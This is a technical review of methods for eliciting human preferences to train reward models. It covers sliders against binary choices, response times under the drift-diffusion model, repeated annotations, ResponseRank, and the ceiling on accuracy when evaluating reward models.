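In a driving simulation with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared a slider with a choice that included an "about equal" option. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match. After 20 well-chosen questions, the match was just under 0.8 with the choice and nearly 0.9 with the slider. The simulated users' errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, where 1 is the distance from the middle of the slider to its end, but in a pilot with three people, 0.35 fitted best.

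Two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, then used a real robot that served drinks. After ten questions, the researchers tested how well the model predicted ten further slider answers. In the second study, the average log-likelihood was −28.8 after training on slider answers and −46.0 after training on choices. If these are natural logarithms, a uniform guess over the 21 slider positions would score −30.4. Training on slider answers gave clearly better predictions than training on choices, but only slightly better predictions than a uniform guess.

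Wilde and colleagues considered whether the slider had an advantage because the test also used slider answers. They repeated the analysis for the first study with a test set in which half the answers were choices, and the slider still did significantly better.

Participants' ratings of the movements the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the slider and choices, perhaps because ten questions of either kind were enough for such a simple task. They also found the slider harder to use, rating its ease at 3.6 out of 5 in the second study, compared with 4.6 for choices.

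### The break-even noise level

An amount can take many values, but it is only useful if the noise is low enough. Suppose a person reports the gap g plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a variance of v. The log-likelihood of a report w is −(w − g)² / (2v), plus a constant. Its second derivative with respect to g is −1/v, so one report carries information 1/v, whatever the size of the gap. A binary answer carries p(1 − p). The report is therefore more informative when

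v < 1 / (p(1 − p)) = e^g + 2 + e^(−g).

| Gap | Break-even variance | Break-even standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 57 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 405 | 20.1 |

At a gap of 4, a reported amount is more informative than a choice even if its error has a standard deviation of 7. The standard deviation at which the two are equally informative is always at least 1.5 times the gap, so for any pair, a reported amount is more informative than a choice if the standard deviation of its error is no larger than the gap.

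Reports of amounts have to meet a stricter standard when pairs are near-even. When the gap is 0.1, finding its sign with 95% accuracy takes about 270 × v reports, where v is the variance of the reports. If v is 4, that is 1,080 reports, the same number of answers that a majority vote requires. Asking for amounts reduces this number only if people can report a difference more precisely than they can act on it.

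The extra time it takes to give an amount also lowers the break-even variance. For an even pair, the break-even falls from 4 to 3.7 if an amount takes 8% longer than a choice, and to 2 if it takes twice as long.

To use the formula, an analyst has to convert amounts into log-odds. The size of the slider studies' 0.35 error in log-odds depends on how large a gap the end of the slider represents. If the end represents a gap of 4, the error is 1.4, and the slider is more informative than a choice at every gap it can show. If the end represents a gap of 10, the error is 3.5, and the slider is more informative only for gaps above about 2.3.

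The conversion also assumes that log-odds and amounts measure the same thing, which isn't true for the spelling and medical corrections. If the developer wants to know how much people care, a noisy price is more useful than precise log-odds.

### Errors that don't average out

Collecting more amounts reduces random error but not bias. Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts that when people value an option by choosing from a list of prices, their answers shift toward the middle of the list if the option is hard to compare with the prices. For example, people tend to overvalue a small chance of winning a prize and undervalue a large chance. When Shubatt and Yang instead asked what chance of winning would be as good as a guaranteed payment, the pattern reversed, so the format of the question causes at least part of the bias.

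The same could happen when annotators assign values to responses on a fixed scale. If they rate improvements worth 1 and 9 on a ten-point scale as 3 and 7, the order is still right, but the larger improvement looks only 2.3 times as valuable as the smaller one instead of nine times.

### When comparing beats scoring

Annotators can also score each item separately, leaving the analyst to subtract one score from the other. Two scores reveal an order as well as a difference, so they might seem at least as informative as a comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers to score items or compare them, and then converted the scores into comparisons. For the five tasks with known answers, Shah and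 colleagues give these figures in their later paper:

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time to compare | Median time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |

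Workers made fewer errors and finished sooner when they compared items directly. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one first.

These results apply less directly to willingness to pay and sliders, which ask workers about the difference between two items. When workers score each item separately, the difference between the scores contains the errors in both, and workers may also use the scale differently from one item to the next.

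A score can also show how far apart two items are, so the format with fewer errors per answer may not give the better final estimates. In the theoretical analysis, the error in those estimates depends on the number of items and answers in the same way under both formats. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise in each and on the range of the items' values.

In most cases, the theorem is too imprecise to show whether comparing or scoring is better. Suppose the true values lie between −1 and 1 and the noise in comparisons has a standard deviation of 1. The bounds guarantee that comparing is better only if the noise in scores is about 100 times as large as the noise in comparisons, and that scoring is better only if it is about 1/240 as large.

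In the experiments, when the researchers combined answers from five workers, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for distances between cities (0.17 against 0.33). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, scores did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three tasks that the researchers analyzed this way.

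Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both formats on a few questions with known answers before choosing one. Preferences have no known correct answers, but an analyst can ask people to price the same pairs twice. If the errors are independent, half the variance of the difference between a person's two answers estimates v. This method doesn't detect a bias that affects both answers, such as a pull toward the middle of the scale.

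## Recording response times

Stating an amount or moving a slider takes people extra effort, but a website can record how long each comparison takes without asking them to do more. People will probably decide at once between a correct answer and gibberish, but may hesitate between two similar answers. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, according to Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, although logging them would take little work.

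### How the drift-diffusion model works

In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, a person decides by accumulating noisy evidence. A running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for the first option and falls with evidence for the second. After a time τ, the total is uτ plus a random fluctuation with mean zero and variance τ, where the drift u is the difference in utility between the options. The person picks the first option if the total reaches a barrier at +a, and the second if it reaches −a.

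The probability of picking the first option is 1 / (1 + e^(−2au)), the sigmoid of 2au. Ignoring the response times therefore leaves the Bradley–Terry model, with a score gap of 2au between the options.

The mean decision time follows from a short argument. Let c be +1 if the person picks the first option and −1 if they pick the second. The evidence at the moment of decision is a × c, so its average is a times the mean choice. Since the fluctuations average out to zero, it is also u times the mean decision time. Therefore

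mean choice / mean decision time = u / a.

The mean choice is tanh(au), so the mean decision time is (a/u) × tanh(au), or a² when the drift is zero. Stronger preferences produce quicker decisions on average.

The barrier, a, represents caution. At a drift of 1, raising a from 1 to 2 increases the probability of picking the better option from 88% to 98%, but it also increases the mean decision time from 0.76 to 1.93 seconds. When researchers fitted the model to three datasets of food choices, the average barrier was between 1.1 and 1.4, so a typical participant would take between one and two seconds to decide on an even pair, not counting the time needed to look at the options.

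### What a time adds to a choice

Compared with a drift of zero, a drift of u multiplies the probability of any path of evidence that ends at a × c after time t by

exp(acu − u²t / 2).

Only the end of the path matters for estimating the drift u, so a choice and its time are as informative about u as the full path. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) derive a joint distribution of choices and times with the same form in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. The part of its logarithm that depends on u is acu − u²t/2, whose first derivative with respect to u is ac − ut and whose second is −t. A choice and its time together therefore carry information about the drift equal to the mean decision time, E[t].

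A choice alone carries p(1 − p) of information about the gap. Since the gap is 2au, the choice carries 4a²p(1 − p) of information about the drift u, which equals a² times the variance of c. The table compares the two for a barrier of 1. Its last two columns show the number of answers needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.25 if the analyst knows the barrier.

| Drift | Gap | Information from choice and time (= mean decision time) | Information from choice alone | Answers needed, choices alone | Answers needed, choices and times |
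|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 65 | 64 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 152 | 84 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.482 | 0.071 | 906 | 133 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.332 | 0.0099 | 6,490 | 193 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.00018 | 352,000 | 320 |

When response times are recorded, the number of answers needed to estimate the gap grows in proportion to the gap instead of exponentially. A hundred unanimous answers without times show only that the gap exceeds about 3.5. If they also took an average of 0.33 seconds each, the estimated drift is 3 and the estimated gap is 6, with a 95% range of about 5.3 to 6.7 for the gap.

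Response times barely help with near-even pairs. If the drift is either +u or −u, the log-likelihoods of an answer under the two possibilities differ by 2acu, which does not depend on the response time t. People take equally long to decide whichever option is better, so finding the sign of a gap of 0.1 still takes 1,080 answers.

The information about the drift equals the mean decision time, so every pair yields the same amount per second spent deciding. A near-even pair gives three times as much information per answer as a pair with a gap of 6, but each answer takes three times as long. When reading time is included, close pairs give more information per second, because people spend a larger share of the total time deciding.

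### Estimating utilities from choices and times

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li and colleagues use the relation between choices, times and drift to build an estimator. For each pair, they divide the mean choice by the mean decision time. They then fit a weighted sum of features to these ratios by ordinary linear regression, which estimates the utility function divided by the barrier a. If a is the same for every pair, this gives the correct order of the utilities and the correct relative distances between them, even though a is unknown.

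The method needs repeated answers to each pair. With only one answer, the ratio is the choice c (plus or minus one) divided by the response time t, so the quickest answers dominate the average across pairs. At a drift of 3 and a barrier of 1, that average is about 4 instead of 3, and adding more pairs doesn't correct it. The loss function that Echenique, Fallah and Jordan propose works with one answer per pair, which is all that most preference datasets have. For a single feature with difference x, the resulting estimate is the sum of c × x over all the answers, divided by the sum of t × x². This is the maximum-likelihood estimate in the drift-diffusion model.

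Li and colleagues first tested their estimator on simulated people choosing among ten options with five features, checking how often each method identified the best option after 50 questions. As they scaled up the utilities, the estimator based on choices alone improved at first, because the best option stood out more, and then got worse, because nearly all the answers became predictable. Favouring pairs with weak preferences helped at moderate scales but failed at large ones, where hardly any close pairs were left. The estimator that used response times did better than both, especially when preferences were strong, though the times made little difference when preferences were weak.

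In a second set of tests, an algorithm had a fixed number of seconds to find a person's favourite option. In each phase, it asked questions, estimated the utilities and dropped the options that looked worst. Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three experiments on food choices, with 42, 31 and 39 people, and then simulated each participant's answers and response times. Using response times reduced the error rate in all three datasets. Because the fitted model generated the answers, these tests don't show whether people decide this way.

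The design that favoured weak preferences came last of the three main methods, behind choices alone with a design that ignores preference strength. In the earlier test, it had used the true utilities to find close pairs, and every question had counted equally against the budget. Here it had to rely on its own estimates from the previous phase, and close pairs used up more of the budget because they take longer to answer. That extra time is probably not the full explanation, since at a barrier of 1, choices on an even pair still carry more than 30 times as much information about the drift per second of decision time as choices at a drift of 3. Poor early estimates may have contributed more to the poor result.

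### Guarding against a bad estimate of the mean time

The training data for a text or image reward model rarely includes the same pair twice, so a developer would have to predict the mean decision time from the pair's features. With a barrier of 1, the obvious loss is then (c − r × t̂)², where r is the model's estimate of the drift and t̂ is the predicted mean time. But an error in t̂ causes an error in r. If the true drift is 3 and t̂ is 20% too low, r is 25% too high, at 3.75.

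Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, add a correction that uses the observed time t and a rough first estimate of the drift, r₀:

loss = (c − (t − t̂) × r₀ − r × t̂)².

If t̂ is too low, the observed times exceed it on average, and the new term corrects most of the error. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t̂ and r₀. In the example, if r₀ is 2.4 instead of 3, the final estimate is 3.15. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. To use it, the developer fits r₀ and t̂ on one half of the data and the final reward model on the other half, or uses all the data for both steps.

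The protection is weakest where the first estimate, r₀, is least accurate. A developer would usually get r₀ from choices alone, which provide little information about the size of a strong preference. If r₀ were 10 in this example, the final estimate would be 1.25, which is further off than the estimate from the simple loss. An accurate t̂ would prevent this error.

For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that their estimator's large-sample variance is at most that of ordinary logistic regression on the choices. They also show that this variance grows only linearly with the size of the rewards, whereas the usual bounds for choices alone grow exponentially. For a single pair, doubling the drift from 3 to 6 doubles the variance when response times are used and multiplies it by 400 when only choices are used.

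In simulations with randomly generated neural networks as the true rewards, using response times improved the estimates of reward size much more than the decisions. At a barrier of 2.5, the mean squared error was 20.2 with the logistic loss, 13.2 with the simple time-based loss and 10.1 with the orthogonal time-based loss. Compared with the logistic loss, the orthogonal loss halved the error but reduced the reward lost from picking the wrong option by only 18%. The simple loss reduced that lost reward by almost as much.

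The largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that several models generated from text prompts. The human responses were simulated. PickScore, an existing reward model, supplied the "true" rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. The orthogonal loss again had the lowest error. The experiment shows that the method can train a network on realistic inputs if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but it provides no evidence about how long people take to choose between images.

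### When people disagree

Times also help when a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones, because they show which side cares more.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) gives a condition under which choices and response times reveal which option is better, without assuming a sigmoid or any other shape for the noise. The paper assumes that answers are faster when the perceived difference is larger, and that perceived differences average out to the true one. The condition is that, at every time cutoff, more of the answers given so far favour the first option than the second. Perceived differences above any given size then favour the first option at least as often as the second, so the average perceived difference, which equals the true one, must also favour the first.

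Suppose 60% of answers come from a perceived advantage of 1 for the first option and 40% from an advantage of 4 for the second. The first option wins the vote, but the second is better by 1 on average. The quick answers all favour the second option, so the condition fails and the analyst knows not to trust the majority. In the plain drift-diffusion model, both choices take equally long, so the majority is always right when everyone has the same drift. As Echenique, Fallah and Jordan point out, this approach mainly recovers the order of the options and doesn't measure the distance between them.

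Echenique and colleagues (2026) estimate the average drift in a population where each anonymous person answers once. They give each choice a weight that depends on its response time. With a barrier of 1, the weight is 4 for an answer after 0.2 seconds, 0.16 after one second, and nearly zero after two seconds. The average of the weighted choices is an unbiased estimate of the average drift, however the drifts vary. No other smooth weighting has this property.

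In the earlier population, 80% of people prefer the first response by 1 in log-odds and 20% prefer the second by 8, so the second loses the vote despite being better on average. At a barrier of 1, the minority decides in 0.25 seconds and the majority in 0.92 seconds, and the weights restore the minority's influence. If the analyst knows the barrier, about 120 answers are enough to identify the second response as better 95% of the time.

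When the barrier is unknown, Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the quickest answers. The drift has hardly any effect over very short times, so the rarity of very quick answers depends mainly on the distance to the barrier. The quickest answers are also the most likely to be accidents, however. With 5,000 answers and a true barrier of 1.25, the estimate would fall almost to zero if 2% of the answers were stray clicks with no decision time.

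The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person from choices alone. With 5,000 anonymous answers, the estimate from choices and response times pointed within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for the estimate from choices alone. Both estimates were close, which isn't surprising with only two features. The comparison is still informative because the target gave response times no built-in advantage.

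Response times may also help a model adapt to a new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers models that infer a person's preferences from a few examples in the prompt. It proves that such models can't adapt to every new person from binary choices alone but can when response times are included, again assuming a drift-diffusion process with a known barrier.

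### Evidence from real decisions

People tend to decide faster when their preferences are stronger. Sawarni and colleagues cite Konovalov and Krajbich's *Revealed Strength of Preference* (2019), among other work, for this pattern. Whether response times improve predictions is a harder question.

John Clithero tested this in 2018 with 31 people and 18 snacks, in an experiment that Li and colleagues describe. Participants compared a reference snack with each of the other 17 ten times. Clithero fitted the drift-diffusion model to their answers and response times, then used it to predict their choices in a second task with different pairs of snacks. It predicted the choice probabilities more accurately than a sigmoid model that didn't use response times. This is a good test because the data came from real people and the predictions were for pairs that the model hadn't been fitted to.

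Echenique, Fallah and Jordan found a similar benefit in the data on choices between rewards today and rewards later. They fitted a model to 100 choices per person and predicted 40 more, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times improved the predictions and also made participants appear more patient.

In the same analysis, about 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the drift-diffusion model were exactly right, only about 80% would have, so people's times seem to have varied less than the model predicts.

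All these decisions were short and simple. Comparing two pages of text is a different task, so the same benefit may not appear there.

### What else affects response times

The mean time is easy to distort. The next table shows how several problems change the estimate for a pair with a true gap of 6. The analyst is assumed to use a barrier of 1 and to have enough choices for a precise estimate in each case. In the row with the pause, one answer in every hundred takes five minutes too long.

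| Problem | Gap estimated from choices alone | Gap estimated from choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 2% of choices are coin flips, with typical times | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 seconds of reading counts as decision time | 6 | 4.6 |
| The true barrier is 1.2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| One answer in a hundred includes a five-minute pause | 6 | 0.6 |

Recording response times makes the estimate much less sensitive to careless choices, because it no longer depends on counting rare reversals, but it also makes the estimate sensitive to pauses. Li and colleagues warn that this could be a problem on crowdsourcing sites, where people's attention varies, and suggest using eye-tracking to detect lapses. A simpler remedy is to cap or discard extreme times. Capping the extra pause at three seconds would bring the estimate in the last row back up to about 5.5. Li and colleagues followed Clithero's own rule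 when preparing his data, dropping answers faster than 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations slower than average.

Reading time is harder to remove. In the food experiments, the time spent on everything except deciding averaged between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds. Li and colleagues found that leaving this time in hardly affected their algorithm's ability to find the best option. But finding the best option depends only on the order of the options, and leaving reading time in makes large gaps between them look smaller relative to small ones. With a barrier of 1 and 0.64 seconds of other activity, gaps of 2, 6 and 12 would appear in the ratio 1 to 1.9 to 2.3 instead of 1 to 3 to 6.

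Sawarni and colleagues seem to be mistaken in arguing that a small error in the assumed reading time has only a second-order effect on their estimator. The error shifts the observed times and the predicted mean by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same and the correction term doesn't correct the error. Their method would therefore underestimate the gap in the third row as much as the simple method does.

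Reading two text responses can take far longer than choosing between them, and reading time depends on their length. If an analyst subtracts the same reading time from every pair, long responses will seem closer in value than short ones. Even unbiased variation in reading time can hide differences in decision time. Suppose people take one second on average to decide an even pair after reading it. The mean decision times for gaps of 6 and 10 then differ by 0.13 seconds. If reading times vary with a standard deviation of five seconds, that difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 11,500 answers to each pair. The problem is smaller when people deliberate for longer, because the differences between decision times grow.

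Annotators also differ in speed. A cautious annotator with a high barrier takes longer on every question, so an analyst who pools response times across annotators will mistake caution for weak preferences. Estimating a separate barrier for each annotator would solve this, but only if the dataset identifies annotators and each one answers enough questions.

A varying starting point is less of a concern. In some experiments, errors are faster than correct answers, which the basic model can't explain. To account for this, an extended version lets the evidence start closer to one barrier or the other at random. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan prove that mean choice divided by mean time still equals u/a in this version, as long as the starting point is neutral on average. If people lean toward the option on the left, randomizing the positions makes the starting point neutral on average again.

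The barrier can also change from question to question. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) notes that the basic model can't account for changes in caution or processing speed as people learn over a series of trials. An annotator who speeds up with practice, or hurries near the end of a shift, would seem to have stronger preferences in later answers.

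Changes in caution distort estimates most when they depend on the subject. Suppose an annotator compares two poems, then two pieces of medical advice, with a drift of 3 in both cases. They use a barrier of 1 for the poems and 1.5 for the medical advice, because a mistake there would be serious. The true gaps are 6 and 9. The medical decision takes 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.33 for the poems, so an analyst who assumes a barrier of 1 for both will estimate the medical gap as about 4 and wrongly conclude that the annotator has a stronger preference about the poems.

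## Using several annotators and checking the learned spacing

If four annotators compare the same two responses, their votes give a rough measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on response time. A 4–0 vote suggests a strong preference and a 2–2 vote a weak one. But the votes are only four draws with the same choice probability, so very different preference strengths can produce the same vote.

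| Gap | 4–0 (either way) | 3–1 | 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 99% | 1% | 0.004% |

A 2–2 vote is good evidence of a small gap, since it is 200 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 4. A 4–0 vote rules out much less, because one in eight even pairs produces such a vote, and it is only 1.06 times as likely at a gap of 6 as at a gap of 4.

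Votes are more useful for sorting pairs by strength. Suppose the gaps in a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The average gap size is then 0.8 for pairs with a 2–2 vote, 1.1 for 3–1 and 2.3 for 4–0. The groups overlap a great deal. Among the unanimous pairs, a tenth have gaps smaller than 0.7 and a tenth have gaps larger than 4.

### Repeating a pair or asking about a new one

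Extra answers about the same pair cost money that could pay for new pairs. For fitting a reward model, new pairs are usually the better use of that money, because the model's features never capture everything about a pair. Repeated answers reduce the noise in people's choices, but not the error from what the features miss.

For example, suppose the gaps in some category of pairs vary around an average near zero with a standard deviation of 1. One answer to each of 1,000 pairs estimates that average with a standard error of 0.076, compared with 0.094 for four answers to each of 250 pairs.

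In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of dividing up 50,000 answers. They trained language models to predict what share of people would prefer each response, some on 5,000 pairs with ten answers each and others on 50,000 pairs with one answer each. For Gemma-2-9B, the best model trained on single answers had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for the best one trained on repeated answers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.089 and 0.103.

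The models trained on single answers learned by reinforcement learning, while those trained on repeated answers learned by imitating written examples, so the training method may explain part of the difference. With a different reward formula, the Qwen model trained on single answers did worse than both models trained on repeated ones. The answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people.

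A developer who collects repeated answers should keep all of them. Many datasets record only the majority vote, which exaggerates the gaps. At a gap of 1, one person picks the better response 73% of the time, but a majority of five picks it 88% of the time, the rate expected from one person at a gap of 1.95. A gap of 3 likewise appears as 6.9, so the ratio between the two gaps rises from 3 to about 3.5.

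Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse this for models that use a weighted sum of features. With m answers per example, training on majority votes inflates the weights by a factor that grows as √m, while training on every answer recovers the right scale. Majority votes also lose information. With many annotators, the majority is uncertain only for examples whose gap is within about 1/√m of zero, and only those examples help locate the boundary between the two choices. The variance of the weights' direction therefore falls as 1/√m instead of 1/m.

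Majority votes have an advantage when the assumed curve is wrong or annotators follow different curves. The majority-vote method then keeps improving slowly as m grows, while the variance under the method that uses every answer stops falling. So majority voting can help a developer who needs only the order and doesn't trust the sigmoid. In experiments on two real datasets and a partly simulated one, however, Cheng and colleagues found that using every answer gave better-calibrated predictions and fewer errors.

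A dataset can also mix examples labelled once with examples labelled several times. *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021), which concerns whether one sentence follows from another, replaces 10,000 examples that have one label with 1,000 that have ten. The model trains on the single labels first and then on the repeated ones. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) explains why this might help. A model trained on single labels was overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 0.414, compared with 0.732 for people's answers. Adding examples with several labels corrected this much better than smoothing the predictions did.

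For a test set, repeated answers matter more, and evidence from AI judges suggests that extra items can't replace them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that on three of four benchmarks, two judges scoring 30 items gave more reliable results than one judge could with any number of items. The size of this effect depends on which judges are in the pool.

The number of repeated judgments needed varies. In *RAR^2* (2026), which trains models on criteria scored by an AI judge, two or more judgments per criterion were enough to estimate its reliability, and the benefit levelled off at five. Tests with human raters may need many more. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items.

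### Ranking comparisons by strength

Even if votes, stated strengths and response times can't measure a gap, they may still show which of two gaps is larger. Timo Kaufmann and colleagues use only this information in *ResponseRank* (December 2025). Their method has four steps:

1. Group comparisons made under similar conditions, such as those by one annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest by the chosen signal, for instance from the fastest answer to the slowest.
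3. Add an artificial item, the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking and fix its score at zero.
4. Train the reward model so that its score gaps reproduce the rankings.

Here a gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks. The probability that a comparison with gap s comes next is e^s divided by the sum of e^gap over everything not yet ranked, including the anchor, which contributes e^0 = 1.

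Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the signal marks the first as the stronger preference. If the reward model gives them gaps of 3 and 1, the probability of the ranking is

e³ / (e³ + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.62,

and the loss, minus its logarithm, is 0.48. If the model gives gaps of 1 and 3 instead, the probability falls to 0.11 and the loss rises to 2.2. The ordinary logistic loss is 0.36 in both cases, because it checks only that each chosen response scores higher.

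The anchor preserves the direction of each preference because a negative gap would place a comparison below the anchor, which would contradict the ranking and raise the loss.

When a group has one comparison, the ranking contains only that comparison and the anchor. The ranking's probability is e^s / (e^s + 1), the sigmoid of the gap s, so the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. A developer can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with comparisons that have only a choice.

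Grouping keeps differences in annotators' speed from distorting the model, since each annotator's own ranking may still be right. The method also needs no formula to convert seconds or votes into log-odds.

One ranking shows that a gap is larger than another but not by how much. Many overlapping rankings can together give the order of all the gaps, which determines their relative sizes if the options are dense enough to include approximate midpoints. The common scale still has to come from noise in the data or from regularization, as it does with the ordinary loss.

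### Tests of ResponseRank

The researchers first used simulated choices and response times, in 100 runs with 50 training comparisons each. The comparisons were divided into five groups that differed in response speed. The simulations used three models of choice: one without errors, one based on the sigmoid, and a drift-diffusion model. In the last two, about 8% of choices favored the worse option.

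*ResponseRank* matched the Bradley–Terry baseline with 61% to 83% of the data. With all the data, its accuracy was 82.1% against the baseline's 77.7% without errors, 80.8% against 76.9% with the sigmoid, and 77.7% against 76.3% with drift-diffusion. When the researchers shuffled the response times, accuracy fell to 67–69%, so the gain came from the times, not the form of the loss. Ranking all five groups together also did worse than the baseline according to the paper's tables, although its text describes the result as slightly better.

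The next test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses, with four annotations per pair. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged the results over 30 runs, and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts and responses.

| Signal used for ranking | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
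| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Agreement added 3.0 points and matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response times did no better than a random order.

The researchers suggest that response times were a poor signal because they included the time annotators spent rating several qualities and writing justifications. Within one annotator's answers, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with consensus. They suggest that stated strength suffered from noisy self-reports and too few clear preferences. There were only two levels of strength, and slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so a third of the comparisons had no partner to rank against.

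The agreement signal combines how many annotators prefer each response with how strongly they say they prefer it. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, and the score is the total for the more popular response minus the total for the other, divided by four. For example, if one response gets two clear votes and one slight vote and the other gets one slight vote, the score is (2.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. Part of the signal's benefit may therefore come from the stated strength of the preferences.

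The comparison with the baseline is also uneven, because the baseline used only one of the four answers to each pair and the agreement score used all four. Matching the baseline with 30% fewer pairs therefore took 2.8 times as many answers. The paper presents agreement as a proof of concept and doesn't test whether collecting the extra answers on new pairs would have worked better.

The extra information doesn't fully explain the improvement. Using the same agreement scores as soft labels in the ordinary loss gave a gain of only 0.5 points (p = 0.314), so ranking seems to be a better way to use them, at least on this dataset.

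Longer rankings helped only when the signal was good. Agreement rankings had 4.6 comparisons on average, and cutting them to two reduced the gain. But after the researchers shuffled the strengths of half the comparisons, the long rankings did worse than the baseline, while two-comparison rankings were much less affected.

A final experiment tested whether better reward models lead to better behaviour. In three simulated robot tasks and a highway-merging task, the strength signal was the true difference in reward. *ResponseRank* gave a higher final reward in three of the four tasks and a lower one in the fourth. With five runs each, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

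### The accuracy ceiling

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model puts responses in the right order. The usual check on a fitted model, accuracy on held-out choices, mostly tests the same thing.

That accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. If a pair has choice probability p, the best prediction is the more popular response, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). A model's expected accuracy therefore can't exceed the average of max(p, 1 − p) over the test pairs. The ceiling is 98% if every gap is 4, and 52.5% if every gap is 0.1. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the ceiling is 78%, so a model with 75% accuracy can improve by only about 3 percentage points.

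It is hard to estimate the ceiling on accuracy from a few votes per pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers judged each pair of AI-generated graphics, uses the average share of votes in the majority, 74.1%, as the ceiling. But that share would average 69% even if all five designers chose at random, so it can be far above the ceiling for predicting a single answer. A model that predicts majority votes could also exceed it, because majority votes are more predictable than single answers.

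A better starting point is how often two annotators agree, because chance doesn't inflate that rate. If they agree on a share A of pairs, the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting single answers lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. The same bounds apply when one person answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged pairs twice favoured the same response 68% of the time overall. If all the other cases were reversals and the two answers were independent, no model could correctly predict these people's choices on such pairs more than 80% of the time.

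Accuracy near the ceiling is still weak evidence about spacing, because stretching all the gaps leaves every predicted winner unchanged. In Li and colleagues' tables, temperature scaling (dividing a model's log-odds by one fitted constant) reduced Gemma's error on vote shares from 0.116 to 0.084 but left its agreement with the majority unchanged at 80.74%.

Accuracy also does not fully predict how well a reward model will work in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured how closely accuracy tracks the reward lost by the resulting policy. With a fixed number of test comparisons, including more responses per prompt made accuracy track that loss more closely when the policy picked the best of several responses, but not noticeably when the policy learned by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

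### Comparing gaps with votes

The simplest check on spacing is to sort test pairs by their votes and compare the model's average gap in each group. In the normal example above, the average should be about three times as large for 4–0 pairs as for 2–2 pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) ran a similar check and found that reward models gave similar gaps to pairs that annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on, even when the models had trained on every annotator's labels.

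The votes in such a check have to be independent of the strength measure. Khorasani and colleagues tested strength labels against the same annotations that had produced them, so the 100% agreement they found at every strength is uninformative.

Calibration is a stricter test. Among pairs where the model predicts 80%, people should pick the first response 80% of the time. With one answer per pair, a developer can check this only for groups of pairs. In a group that averages 80%, every pair could have a choice probability of 80%, or 60% of the pairs could be certain and the other 40% even. The developer needs repeated answers to the same pairs to distinguish these cases.

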